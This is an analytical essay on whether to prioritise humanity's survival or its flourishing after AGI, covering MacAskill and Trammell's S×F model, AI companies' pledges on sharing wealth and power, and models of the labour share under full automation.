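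Other readers defended maxipok as practical advice. They argued that a single counterexample does not refute a rule of thumb, which should be judged by how well it works compared with other rules people might actually follow. Maxipok is also easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia could perhaps promise not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on what sort of world to build.

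One reader proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lasting changes for the worse would leave less than 10% of the value otherwise available and so would count as existential catastrophes. This preserves much of maxipok but makes the rule less distinctive, because someone working to stop bad values from becoming permanent would then be reducing existential risk, even if humanity was never in danger of dying out.

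### Survival times flourishing

MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, put the two ways of improving the future into one formula:

$$EV \approx S \times F$$

$S$ ("surviving") is the chance of getting through this century without something that makes a worthless future almost certain. $F$ ("flourishing") is the expected value of the future if humanity survives in this sense. Value is measured on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future, one better than 99.99% of the ways things might go, is 1. A future counts as nearly worthless if it is within 0.001 of zero. The formula leaves out the value of the years before 2100. It also treats the chance of surviving later centuries as fixed, so that chance doesn't affect comparisons between actions.

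MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, gives an illustration in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving ($S$) and the future, if it does survive, is worth 10% of the best feasible one ($F$). He says his own views are close to this. The expected value of the future is then 0.08. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Leaving $S$ at 80% but ensuring that any surviving civilisation achieved the best feasible future would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising $F$ from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

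In general, the ratio between the two losses is

$$\frac{S(1-F)}{F(1-S)}$$

so it depends heavily on $F$, as the following figures show for $S$ = 80%.

| Value if humanity survives ($F$) | Loss from failing to survive | Loss from failing to flourish | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.002 | 0.792 | 396 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

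Survival is the larger problem only if $F$ is higher than $S$. Nobody can measure $F$, and MacAskill's own estimate has changed a lot. *Convergence and Compromise*, another essay in the series, reports that he used to put it below 1%. Raising $F$ from 1% to 10% divides the ratio by 11.

The ratio also depends on where we draw the line between failing to survive and failing to flourish. Suppose that $F$ is 10% because a surviving civilisation has a one in ten chance of a future worth 0.9, and otherwise gets one worth about 0.01. With the line at 0.001, both count as survival and the ratio is 36. With the line at 0.1, as in the weaker form of Dichotomy, the poor futures count as existential catastrophes. $S$ then falls to 8%, $F$ rises to 90%, and failing to survive becomes about 100 times the larger problem, even though the possible futures and their probabilities are the same. The figure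 of 36 is therefore good evidence that avoiding extinction and AI takeover could leave most of the achievable value unrealised, if $F$ is low, but it should not persuade anyone who already counts a permanently mediocre future as a catastrophe.

$S$ and $F$ may also be connected. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and $F$ at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and $F$ at 1%. The averages are still 20% and 10%. But 95% of the preventable catastrophes are in the badly run world, where survival is worth little, so preventing one saves a future with an average $F$ of only 1.9%. This makes work on survival about a fifth as valuable as it first appears. The numbers are invented, and a higher risk could instead go with a higher $F$. For example, if very capable AI turns out to need little computing power, AI takeover would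 be more likely, but the same amount of computing power could also support more of value.

### Why a good world might fall far short

The case for a low $F$ comes mainly from Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*. They call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one, and near-best if it achieves at least 90%. They argue that even if humanity survives, mostly-great futures are rare unless people make a serious effort to aim for them.

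Moorhouse and MacAskill define amounts of value using gambles. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of the second. If their conclusion is right, we should therefore hope for a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction rather than a guarantee of many futures that would seem wonderful to us. They admit that this is not intuitive, and add that hoping for a gamble does not make it right to take one on other people's behalf.

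Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with serious moral flaws, such as slavery or the subjugation of women, and often even the victims did not see these as wrong. According to many moral outlooks, today's societies have flaws just as serious. Opponents of abortion can point to over 70 million abortions a year, and people who care about animals can point to the tens of billions that live in misery on farms. These outlooks cannot all be right, but if any of them is, a society can be rich and fairly content while losing much of its potential value.

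Greater wealth and freedom would fix some flaws and leave others. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, who are free to live as they like, at peace, and surrounded by restored nature. It could still go wrong in ways that its inhabitants might not notice:

- **Digital minds:** Their owners might treat them as property, which could be a terrible wrong if they have interests. If they instead receive full voting rights and multiply quickly, they could soon outvote everyone else, and distinctively human values might disappear.
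- **Wellbeing:** A society might fill itself with blissful minds that have no friends, knowledge or freedom. If only experience matters, that could be ideal, and a society of artists and scholars might be a waste.
- **Population:** If total wellbeing is what counts, a small and very happy population loses nearly all the value that a vast one could have. On some other theories, a vast population of short lives could be worse than nothing.
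- **Space:** Whoever arrives first might claim most of the resources beyond the solar system. Equal shares might go to people who waste them, and some environmentalists would rather leave other worlds alone.

Several of these have no safe option, because the choice that one moral theory favours is a disaster on another.

The next step is the claim that such flaws multiply. Suppose that the value of the future is the product of five factors, each scored from 0 to 1. With 50% on every factor, the future is worth

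$$0.5^5 \approx 0.03$$

or about 3% of a perfect score. One bad score can spoil several good ones. For example, scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.02. A person's life can be a little like this, because severe depression may ruin a life that is going well in every other respect.

If the five scores are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is again worth about 0.03. Hardly any future scores well on all five factors, so Moorhouse and MacAskill put the best feasible future in this model at about 0.48. The average future is worth about 6.5% of that, not far from MacAskill's 10%.

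The model's results depend heavily on the five factors being independent. As it stands, only about one future in 1,300 has a value above 50%. If the scores always rose and fell together, perhaps because a society wise enough to get one question right would get the others right too, about one in eight would, and the average value would rise from 3% to 17%. The model also assumes that the scores should be multiplied. But a society that treats animals badly may still have friendships and discoveries that keep their full worth. Averaging the scores instead would give the future with five scores of 50% a value of 50%. The model shows how a good-looking future could have a low value, but it is weak evidence that most do.

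### Satiable and linear values

How demanding people should be about the future also depends on whether their values are satiable or linear. Modest resources nearly satisfy satiable values. On linear values, twice the resources, equally well used, are always twice as good. Let $r$ be the number of star systems with a flourishing society, out of about $10^{22}$ that humanity could reach, and suppose that somebody's satiable values follow

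$$V = \frac{r}{r+1}$$

If value levels off quickly as flourishing star systems are added, one system can achieve half of all possible value and nine can achieve 90%. On linear values, one system achieves only one part in $10^{22}$. Even a superb civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great on linear values, because a civilisation would have to settle most of those galaxies and put their resources to almost exactly the best use.

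If values are satiable, most futures without a catastrophe would seem to be close to the best possible, which would support Dichotomy. But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most versions of satiable values are also hard to satisfy.

A person might think that value levels off as the total amount of good in the universe grows. The universe is probably vast and may contain many alien civilisations, so humanity could add only a tiny amount to that total. Over such a small range the value curve is almost straight, so this person should act much as if her values were linear.

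She could instead apply the ceiling only to the difference that humanity makes. She must then decide how to count suffering. If she applies the formula separately to good and bad star systems and subtracts, a future with $10^{22}$ good systems and two bad ones is worth about $1 - \tfrac{2}{3}$, or a third, so two bad systems are enough to prevent a mostly-great future. If she subtracts the bad systems first and then applies the formula, those two hardly matter, and good futures become easy to reach. But this second method has a very odd consequence. If a million galaxies of happiness exactly cancel a million galaxies of misery, the future is worth 0, the same as extinction, and one more happy star system would raise its value to a half.

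Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that relaxed views about the future are unlikely to be right. They show that such views are hard to state as a formula without strange results, but linear values have strange results too. Someone with linear values should much prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. If every precise theory has an absurd consequence, it is not obvious that we should give up the ordinary judgement that a happy, free and peaceful world would be most of the way to the best.

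### A prosperous world may be enough

Moorhouse and MacAskill give some reason to distrust many people's intuition that the common-sense utopia is already close to ideal. They argue that people tend to think one more improvement would make their lives nearly perfect, then want something else once they have it. We may be making the same mistake about whole societies. But this tendency to want more could also mean that people who live in near-best conditions fail to appreciate them.

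Suppose that survival would certainly lead to the common-sense utopia, which is worth 0.8 on a satiable view and almost nothing on a linear one. A person who can't decide between the two views might give them equal weight, which would put her $F$ at about 40%. With $S$ at 80%, the loss from failing to flourish is still six times the loss from failing to survive. The loss from failing to survive is larger only if her $F$ is higher than $S$. That can't happen while $S$ is 80%, because even complete confidence in the satiable view would put $F$ at only 80%. If $S$ were 50%, about 63% confidence in the satiable view would be enough.

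This calculation assumes that the best feasible future is equally important on both views, but there are other ways to compare them. Moorhouse and MacAskill applied several methods to a choice between a safe option, with a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, and a risky one, with a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The risky option was far worse than extinction under one method and much better than the safe option under another. Philosophers disagree about which method to use.

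### Whether anyone can raise $F$

A large problem is a poor choice of work if nobody can do anything about it. With $S$ = 80% and $F$ = 10%, a project that removes 1% of the risk to survival does as much good as one that removes about 0.03% of the shortfall in flourishing. Removing even that much is harder than it may sound, because the shortfall includes everything that could go wrong with civilisation for ever after. MacAskill and Trammell say that if their case fails, it is probably because too little can be done to reduce this shortfall.

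A company or foundation can do some work on survival without much agreement from others, such as stockpiling protective equipment against a pandemic or paying for AI safety research. But rights for digital minds and rules for dividing up space would probably need laws, often international ones, and the people who lose by them would object. Superintelligence might also arrive before a new field working on these questions could do anything useful, since the fields of AI safety and AI governance took many years to develop.

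MacAskill and Trammell reply that few people have tried, so nobody should be confident that the work is hopeless, and that some opportunities will close early. They guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival. Judging by what Americans will pay to reduce their own risk of death, a 0.1 percentage point cut in the chance of a catastrophe that kills them all should be worth over $1 trillion to them. There is no comparable demand for putting distant galaxies to good use. This lack of demand suggests that the first efforts could achieve a lot, but also that they will get little support. MacAskill claims only that work on flourishing deserves roughly as much priority as work on survival, which is sensibly more modest than 36 to 1.

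### Futures worse than nothing

MacAskill's series focuses on making good futures better and mostly sets aside futures worse than extinction, such as a solar system full of beings in agony. The $S \times F$ formula can include them, because $F$ is an average and bad futures lower it. But MacAskill and Trammell assume that $F$ is above zero. If it were below zero, raising the chance of survival would do harm.

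A small chance of a very bad future could be enough to make $F$ negative. Suppose a surviving civilisation has a 98% chance of a future worth 0.1 and a 2% chance of one worth −1, which is as bad as the best future is good. $F$ is then 0.098 − 0.02, or about 0.08. MacAskill estimates that suffering should count for perhaps 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. With a weight of 4, $F$ falls to about 0.02, and with a weight of 10 it is about −0.10. The 2% is invented, but anyone who accepts a weight of 10 would need some reason to think the real chance is lower to be sure that survival is good on average.

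MacAskill takes such risks seriously but tentatively gives them lower priority. He expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create terrible ones, and few people have found reliable ways to prevent the worst outcomes. One reader of *Against Maxipok* doubted that there would ever be large numbers of lives not worth living, because beings who could end such lives would do so. The reader allowed a possible exception for beings made to suffer as a threat. But farm animals can't choose to end their lives, and digital minds might not be able to either.

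### Views that do not add up value

The whole calculation requires that we can say how much better one future is than another, and some moral views don't allow this. A person may think that a society of monks and a society of explorers are both good, but that neither is better and they are not equal. Others deny that an outcome can be good except from a particular point of view. People with these beliefs have no value of $F$ to put into the formula. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that such views can be reasonable, but mostly leave them out.

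MacAskill replies that even people who reject ranking outcomes in general would probably agree that a trillion tortured people would be worse than a billion slightly unhappy ones, so they need some substitute for the idea of a better future. Such a substitute is enough to rule out the worst futures, but it isn't enough to calculate the ratio of 36, which depends on saying that one very good future is ten times better than another. People may also have duties that don't depend on how good the far future is, such as parents' special obligations to their children. MacAskill acknowledges that obligations to people alive now generally favour work on survival.

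## Why the question is often left for later

In January 2026, MacAskill complained in Forethought's essay on viatopia that "almost no one" had articulated a positive vision of what comes after superintelligence. David Duvenaud, who holds a chair at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, had much the same view when he and his colleagues ran a workshop on society after AGI in July 2025. He hoped the workshop would make people realise that there was "still basically no plan or positive vision out there", but feared it would instead suggest that experts were calmly handling the situation, according to the institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*.

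Both men want more people to work on the subject, which gives them some reason to describe it as empty. The workshop is some evidence against that description. Its thirteen talks included one on where wealth might concentrate, one on which AI capabilities help states and which help citizens, and one on how people might flourish beside far more powerful beings. But the recordings total only about two hours. Duvenaud's complaint was partly about quality. He thought nobody had yet described a plausible course of events in which human interests are still respected after AGI, and he wished the speakers had been pushed to make more precise claims, even implausible ones. He suggested that experts speculate too little, perhaps because speculation looks amateurish.

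Economists have done more than this complaint implies. Korinek listed eight challenges for economic policy after AGI, with income distribution first and political stability third. The essay series *Forging a New AGI Social Contract* had fourteen contributors when its introduction appeared, including two Google DeepMind researchers. In January 2026 DeepMind advertised for a "Chief AGI Economist". It called the economy one of the "least understood" questions about a world after AGI, according to Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026). Far fewer people work on any of this than build AI, but the distribution of gains is probably the least neglected part.

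### What the developers have published

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all. In June 2026 it again named "widely shared" gains as a goal, according to WTOP News' *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (2026). Those words could describe a fund that shares a tenth of the profits among everyone, or one that shares a thousandth. Sam Altman had also met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a plan for the public to own part of companies like his. That plan would be a much more definite commitment if it were adopted.

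Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has been more specific about where the money would come from. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, governments will probably need to support a large part of the workforce for the long term. He suggested funding a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, but gave no rate for either. He wrote mainly about the United States. For poorer countries, he hoped that cooperation among democracies would spread the benefits, for example through common standards for approving new drugs, but this would not give people there a claim on income.

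On control, OpenAI's Charter rejects uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and Altman's blog post *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) asks for the governance of AGI to be widely and fairly shared. Neither explains who would govern it. Amodei's essay is much more detailed. He would put autonomous weapons under the oversight of courts and legislatures, ban their use at home, and give anyone facing government action access to AI at least as capable as the government's own. He also worries about companies growing strong enough to capture the state, and names a trust meant to hold Anthropic to its mission as one check on his own company. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its AI model, Claude, tells the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate control of society. These measures mostly defend against a sudden seizure of power. People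 who lost their influence gradually, as in the story of the chief executive and her AI adviser, would need other protections.

The developers are vaguest about wellbeing. The economist Kaushik Basu, in *Why artificial general intelligence poses structural risks to society*, praises a post in which Altman wrote that he wanted AGI to help humanity "maximally flourish in the universe". Almost anyone could share that aim, because it leaves open what flourishing is. Amodei's earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* suggested that AI could bring advances in biology, neuroscience, economic development, peace, and work and meaning. He wrote it to give people something inspiring to fight for. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he said that both enthusiasts for faster AI and advocates of safety "seemed—oddly—to have failed" at this task. In his policy essay, he calls meaning and purpose "ultimately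 more important" than income, but leaves them for society as a whole to work out, while policy gives it time by slowing job losses and supporting those affected.

Google and DeepMind researchers have since made a place for such questions in the DeepMind Institute, which opened on 16 September 2026 as a forum for the two companies' staff and outside researchers (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). In one of its first essays, *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Stephen Cave (2026), who directs a Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence, argues that avoiding apocalypse is not enough and that people must decide which transformations they want. Two months earlier, the economist Tyler Cowen had spoken at DeepMind about where people will find meaning, to an audience he called his most philosophical there yet (Cowen, 2026, *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*). This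 is evidence that some people at the companies care about wellbeing, but it doesn't commit the companies to anything. The DeepMind Institute describes its essays as "conversation starters" that do not give Google's official view.

A 2026 survey of the literature, *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, criticises company leaders for mostly talking about curing cancer and solving energy while leaving power and governance for later. This criticism is unfair to Amodei's policy essay but fits much of what the leaders say in public. The survey's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that most positive visions describe a good future and skip the dangerous years before it, when AI is advancing quickly and nobody has settled who will hold power. MacAskill's claim seems too strong as he put it, since people have written about each part of the question. The literature still lacks a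 plan that joins the parts and explains how to reach a good future.

### Survival first

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, put the technical problems first, as is usual, in a July 2026 post quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026). "Even if we solve these hard technical challenges", he wrote, there will be further questions about new economic models, values and purpose. There is a good argument for that order. If AI kills everyone, it won't matter who owns what, and if AI ignores its makers' instructions, a constitution written for it will be worthless. Few researchers can make progress on either problem, and time spent on tax policy would take them away from that work.

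This is a strong reason for those researchers to stay where they are, but a much weaker reason for a tax lawyer or a constitutional historian to wait, because most of them could do little for AI safety anyway. MacAskill treats the two kinds of work as complementary, and the case for focusing on survival alone holds only if a surviving civilisation is likely to do very well. A less important problem can also have an earlier deadline. If a company will sell its shares next year, the question of its ownership cannot wait until alignment is solved, even if alignment is more important.

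### Naming winners, and imposing values

Discussing outcomes early could also make survival less likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of research on AI alignment, warned in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) against giving people a reason to fight over what the first powerful AI would be built to do. If its makers announce that it will serve one country or creed, everyone else has a reason to stop them. He proposed that the AI instead work out what humanity as a whole would want after more thought.

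A small example shows when the warning applies. Suppose that a country has a 20% chance of getting powerful AI before its rival, and that sabotage would raise the chance to 50% but use up 20 units of value. If the winner gets 100 units and the loser gets nothing, sabotage brings an expected 30 units and is worth doing. If both countries have credibly agreed that the winner will get 60 and the loser 40, coming first is worth only 20 more than coming second, so sabotage brings an expected 6 units, less than the 20 it uses up. An early agreement to share therefore removes the motive to fight that naming a single winner creates. Saying nothing can also create that motive, because each side will probably assume that the other means to keep everything.

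The figures depend on both sides believing the promise, and the bargaining over 60 and 40 could go badly. Some things also can't be divided. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* mentions two groups that claim the same holy site. The standard proposal is a lottery, but nobody has worked out how to run one or how to make the loser accept the result. Yudkowsky's warning is therefore a good reason to avoid detailed allocations until the parties can negotiate them, but it isn't a reason to avoid an early promise that every party will get something substantial.

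A related argument is that a few thousand people at a handful of companies have no right to decide how everyone else will live, however wise they are. The researcher Nate Soares expressed this idea in the title of his 2022 essay, *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*. On this view, an engineer who leaves the good life out of the plan is being modest, and one with a detailed vision of it would be more frightening than one with none. People also have a long record of being confident and wrong about morality, which supports the argument.

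This argument is persuasive about personal ideals, such as whether people should spend their lives in art, prayer or sport, but much less so about the rules under which people choose between them. If builders refuse to impose a way of life but leave one board in charge of the machines, that board can impose one later. Even a world in which people may leave any community they dislike needs an authority that nobody can leave, to stop communities from trapping their members. The survey's author thinks liberal societies have usually handled this problem through the state, but expects it to be harder when some parties are vastly more capable than others. Someone has to choose how that authority works. The builders can leave that choice to others, but only if they keep it open.

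### Abundance

Hassabis is impatient with worries about scarcity. In a passage from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, quoted in the newsletter post *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, he remarks that people still ask whether there will be enough money for a basic income, and he points to asteroid mining, nuclear fusion and hydrogen from seawater. Eric Drexler, a writer on advanced technology, makes a more careful argument. According to Forethought, he argues that most people should care much more about whether abundance arrives than about getting a larger share of it, as long as they get some.

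The last condition does most of the work. Take a woman who earns $20,000 a year in a world economy that then grows a hundredfold:

| Change in her share of world income | Her income afterwards |
|---|---|
| No change | $2,000,000 |
| Falls by 90% | $200,000 |
| Falls by 99% | $20,000 |
| Falls by 99.9% | $2,000 |

If the economy grows a hundredfold, a woman who loses nine-tenths of her share of it is still ten times richer than before, and quarrelling over the rest might well be foolish. But if her only income was a wage, and machines now do her job for almost nothing, her share could fall by far more than 99%. She would then be poorer than before, and if her share fell to zero, no amount of growth would help her.

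Some goods also stay scarce, such as the best view of the harbour or victory in a vote. Abundance does not give people power, so it does not settle who has control. It may also be smaller than Hassabis expects. Fourteen researchers at his own company wrote in *From AGI to ASI* that even superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or restore the climate.

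If shares will hardly matter once everyone is rich, that is also a reason not to wait, because those who expect to own the machines would lose little they value by promising others a large share now. An owner who believes in abundance but still refuses presumably thinks shares will matter, perhaps because they bring power.

### One problem at a time

The futurist Kevin Kelly defends Popper's piecemeal engineering under the name "protopianism". The idea appeals partly because utopias have had a poor record since Plato's *Republic*, and one designed in 2026 would probably fare no better. Small reforms also let people notice a mistake before it spreads.

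Amodei gives the example of biological weapons. In 2023 and 2024 he thought that AI might one day help people make them, but nobody knew what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Laws written then could have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported rules that made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results, and began to ask for binding rules once it thought the risks were clear. But Amodei also cites a reason not to wait, the Collingridge dilemma, which is that the effects of a technology are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily.

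MacAskill compares piecemeal reform to a hill-climbing algorithm, a computer procedure that always takes whichever small step leads upwards. It can get stuck on a low hill because reaching a higher one would mean going down first. Anthropic's plan for job losses might get stuck in the same way. WTOP News describes three levels of response, for unemployment of 5%, 10%, and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* prioritises larger unemployment insurance at 10%, and lists basic income, sovereign wealth funds and equity sharing only for the last level. Each step is a sensible response to unemployment at the time, but sharing ownership may be cheapest before unemployment rises at all, as when it was 4.3% and there was no emergency to respond to.

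Several writers have looked for a middle ground between perfect blueprints and pure improvisation, since neither looks attractive. Cave calls his version a pragmatic utopianism of "humility and hope". MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", meaning conditions that would be useful on the way to almost any good future, such as a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. A follower of Popper could support nearly all of these conditions without any theory of the long term, so the two sides may disagree less in practice than their labels suggest. They disagree when an urgent benefit conflicts with a distant one, as in the choice between faster cures and more time for caution.

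### Asking the superintelligence

A reader of MacAskill's essay asked whether a safe superintelligence would be vastly better suited than humans to answer these questions, and it might be. Such a system could forecast the effects of a tax, find flaws in a constitution, and perhaps improve on two and a half thousand years of moral philosophy. MacAskill expects that so much thinking power could make a period of reflection quite short in calendar time. If good answers will be easy to get in 2040, it seems wasteful to work hard on bad ones now.

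However, somebody must decide who may ask a superintelligence the question and whether anyone has to act on the answer. If a board owns the only superintelligence, the board can ask how to share its wealth fairly and then ignore an excellent answer. The AI could also have learned to give answers the board likes. And dividing wealth is partly a bargain between people who want different things, so there may be no correct answer to discover. Some arrangements are therefore needed before the advice arrives. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests giving citizens wide access to superintelligent advisers, so that they can learn how to keep power distributed democratically.

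### What companies and states gain from vagueness

People may also put the question off because an answer would be expensive, and not only because they think they should. Imagine an AI company with a 10% chance of earning $1 trillion a year and a 90% chance of earning $10 billion. Its expected profit is $109 billion a year. If it promises to give away half of any profit above $100 billion, the promise will probably never cost anything, yet it lowers the expected profit by $45 billion, or 41%, because nearly all of that profit comes from the unlikely case the promise covers. Investors would put their money into a competitor that had made no such promise. The company can instead say that gains should be "widely shared", which costs it nothing and may win some goodwill.

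Parts of this explanation are documented. WTOP News reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were moving towards selling shares to the public in June 2026, just as they were publishing goals for sharing the benefits of AI. Few details were available, it says, about Anthropic's $200 million for research on AI's economic effects. President Trump planned to meet AI executives about "giving back" to the public, which he predicted would make AI "very popular". Anthropic was also more exact about safety than about wealth. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's proposed safety rules would cover developers that train models with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Those developers would have 15 days to report a serious incident. Anthropic gave no figure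 for the level of unemployment at which it would consider sharing equity.

The claim that anyone stays vague to protect profits is an inference. The company's plan for job losses could be less exact than its plan for testing dangerous models simply because the tests are needed sooner. Amodei also proposed taxing companies like his own, but this is consistent with the profit explanation. A tax that every competitor pays puts none of them at a disadvantage, so a company could sincerely support one and still refuse to bind itself alone. If the profit explanation is right, people who want firm commitments should ask legislatures for them and expect little from voluntary pledges.

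States have a similar problem, because a government that guarantees its citizens a large share of AI income has less to spend on chips and drones than a rival that guarantees nothing. At Duvenaud's workshop the political scientist Morgan MacInnes, presenting work with Allan Dafoe, argued from past episodes that technological competition has sometimes pressed states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, replied with a model from evolutionary game theory in which citizens' welfare can survive under some conditions, for instance when only two states compete. Neither argument shows that any present government is putting off a settlement for this reason.

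### What happens in the meantime

The main objection to all these reasons for waiting is that, while legislatures put the question off, company law, existing tax rules and whoever first controls the technology will settle it by default, without anyone having to argue for the result.

They also become harder to change, as share sales show. Suppose that investors value a company at $1 trillion because they expect to keep all its profits. If the state announces before the shares are sold that it will take half the profits, buyers pay about $500 billion and the founders and early backers bear the loss. If it announces the same tax after the sale, the buyers bear the loss. They may include pension funds for teachers and nurses, which paid full price and made nothing from the company's earlier rise. The later tax has far more opponents, and they have a fairer complaint. Amodei worries that a whole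 economy could get stuck with very fast growth and extreme inequality. He also thinks that visible risks and public anger about unregulated AI have made policymakers in 2026 unusually open to acting early, though this openness may not last.

Even so, waiting can be right. Suppose that people who decide now have a 60% chance of choosing well, and that people who decide in ten years would have a 90% chance, provided that the matter is still open. Let $c$ be the chance that it closes badly in the meantime. Waiting is better if

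$$0.9\,(1 - c) > 0.6$$

which means that $c$ must be below one in three. If the default has a 30% chance of turning out well by itself, waiting is better as long as $c$ is below one in two. If people can correct an early mistake later, the case for acting now gets stronger. The numbers are invented, but they explain why someone can reasonably want to postpone one part of the question and settle another at once.

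Decisions about how people should spend their free time can mostly wait, because people can try something and change their minds. The exact rate of a tax on AI profits can also wait, because nobody can calculate it well before knowing how large those profits are. But the power to levy that tax and companies' duty to disclose their owners are better settled while a legislature can still make the companies comply.

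## Who would own the wealth if rules stayed as they are

If legislatures keep the existing rules, the income from machines will go to their owners. How much this matters depends on how large that income becomes relative to wages. Economists divide a country's income into the labour share, which people receive for working, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of assets such as buildings, equipment, land and companies. In a June 2026 podcast on the economics of AGI, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel said the labour share had been about 60% for several centuries.

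His guest Philip Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch, suggested that two centuries of machinery have not reduced it more because, in a sense, nobody has fully automated anything yet. A computer may be assembled on a production line with almost no workers, but people built the line and designed the chips. Trammell said that capital receives only about half of what Americans pay for computers and electronics when the whole supply chain is counted.

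### When machines can replace workers

Suppose that an economy combines capital $K$ and labour $L$ to produce output $Y$ as follows:

$$Y = \left[aK^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The weight $a$ lies between 0 and 1. The number $\rho$ is at most 1 and measures how easily capital can stand in for labour. At $\rho = 1$, some fixed number of machines can always replace a worker. When $\rho$ is far below zero, machines and workers are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. If firms compete for workers, the wage equals what one more unit of labour adds to output:

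$$w = \frac{\partial Y}{\partial L} = (1-a)\left(\frac{Y}{L}\right)^{1-\rho}$$

Total wages are $wL$, so the labour share is

$$\frac{wL}{Y} = \frac{(1-a)L^{\rho}}{aK^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\rho}}$$

As capital per worker grows without limit, the labour share tends to zero if $\rho$ is above zero, because $(K/L)^{\rho}$ also grows without limit. If $\rho$ is below zero, that term tends to zero and the labour share tends to 100%. If $\rho = 0$, the labour share stays at $1-a$. Many papers use the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, which is above 1 exactly when $\rho$ is above 0.

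This result follows mathematically from the formula, competitive wages and endless growth in capital per worker, but the algebra doesn't determine the value of $\rho$ or whether capital will keep growing. The table shows how much the outcome depends on $\rho$ when $a$ is 0.4, so that labour starts with 60%.

| $\rho$ | Labour share after capital per worker grows 100-fold | After it grows 10,000-fold | Wage after 100-fold growth, compared with the start |
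|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 94% | 99% | 3.8 times |
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 6.3 times |
| 0.5 | 13% | 1.5% | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.015% | unchanged |

Workers can therefore lose most of their share while their pay rises. At $\rho = 0.5$, a hundredfold increase in capital multiplies the wage by 4.6 and output per worker by 21. But pay can fall in models that treat AI as a separate kind of capital. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI reduces the labour share whenever $\sigma$ is above 1, but it raises the wage unless $\sigma$ is above about 3.

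Wages in the jobs that remain after automation are a poor guide to how workers as a whole are doing. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) shows that automation can shrink total labour income by removing jobs, even as average pay in the surviving jobs holds steady or rises. For example, if 100 people earning $50,000 each become 10 people earning $200,000 each, average pay quadruples, but total pay falls from $5 million to $2 million and 90 people have no wage.

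### The argument of "Capital in the 22nd Century"

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more and earn better returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. In the past, adding machines made workers more valuable and other machines less valuable. If capital and labor complement each other this way, with a substitution parameter $\rho$ of −0.5, a hundredfold increase in capital per worker reduces the total income of capital's owners by about 62%, which keeps inequality from growing without limit.

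The evidence that $\rho$ has been below zero is fairly good. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States. But this is weak evidence of what happens once machines can do new kinds of work. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which capital and labour may be complements for any fixed set of automated tasks, but more data and capital keep enlarging the set until labour has almost no role. Enlarging the set is roughly like raising $a$ in the formula. With $\rho$ at −0.5 and a hundredfold increase in capital per worker, labour receives 94% of income if $a$ is 0.4 but only 9% if $a$ is 0.99.

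Trammell and Patel conclude that almost everything will eventually belong to those who are richest when full automation arrives, or to their heirs, and in particular to those who save and invest most patiently. They need five premises:

1. Machines can make every product, or a substitute that buyers find close enough, and capital is abundant.
2. Capital keeps earning high returns, and some owners earn or save more than others.
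3. Owners pass their wealth on, and the heirs don't squander it.
4. Property stays secure, with no wars or revolutions that wipe out large fortunes.
5. Governments redistribute little.

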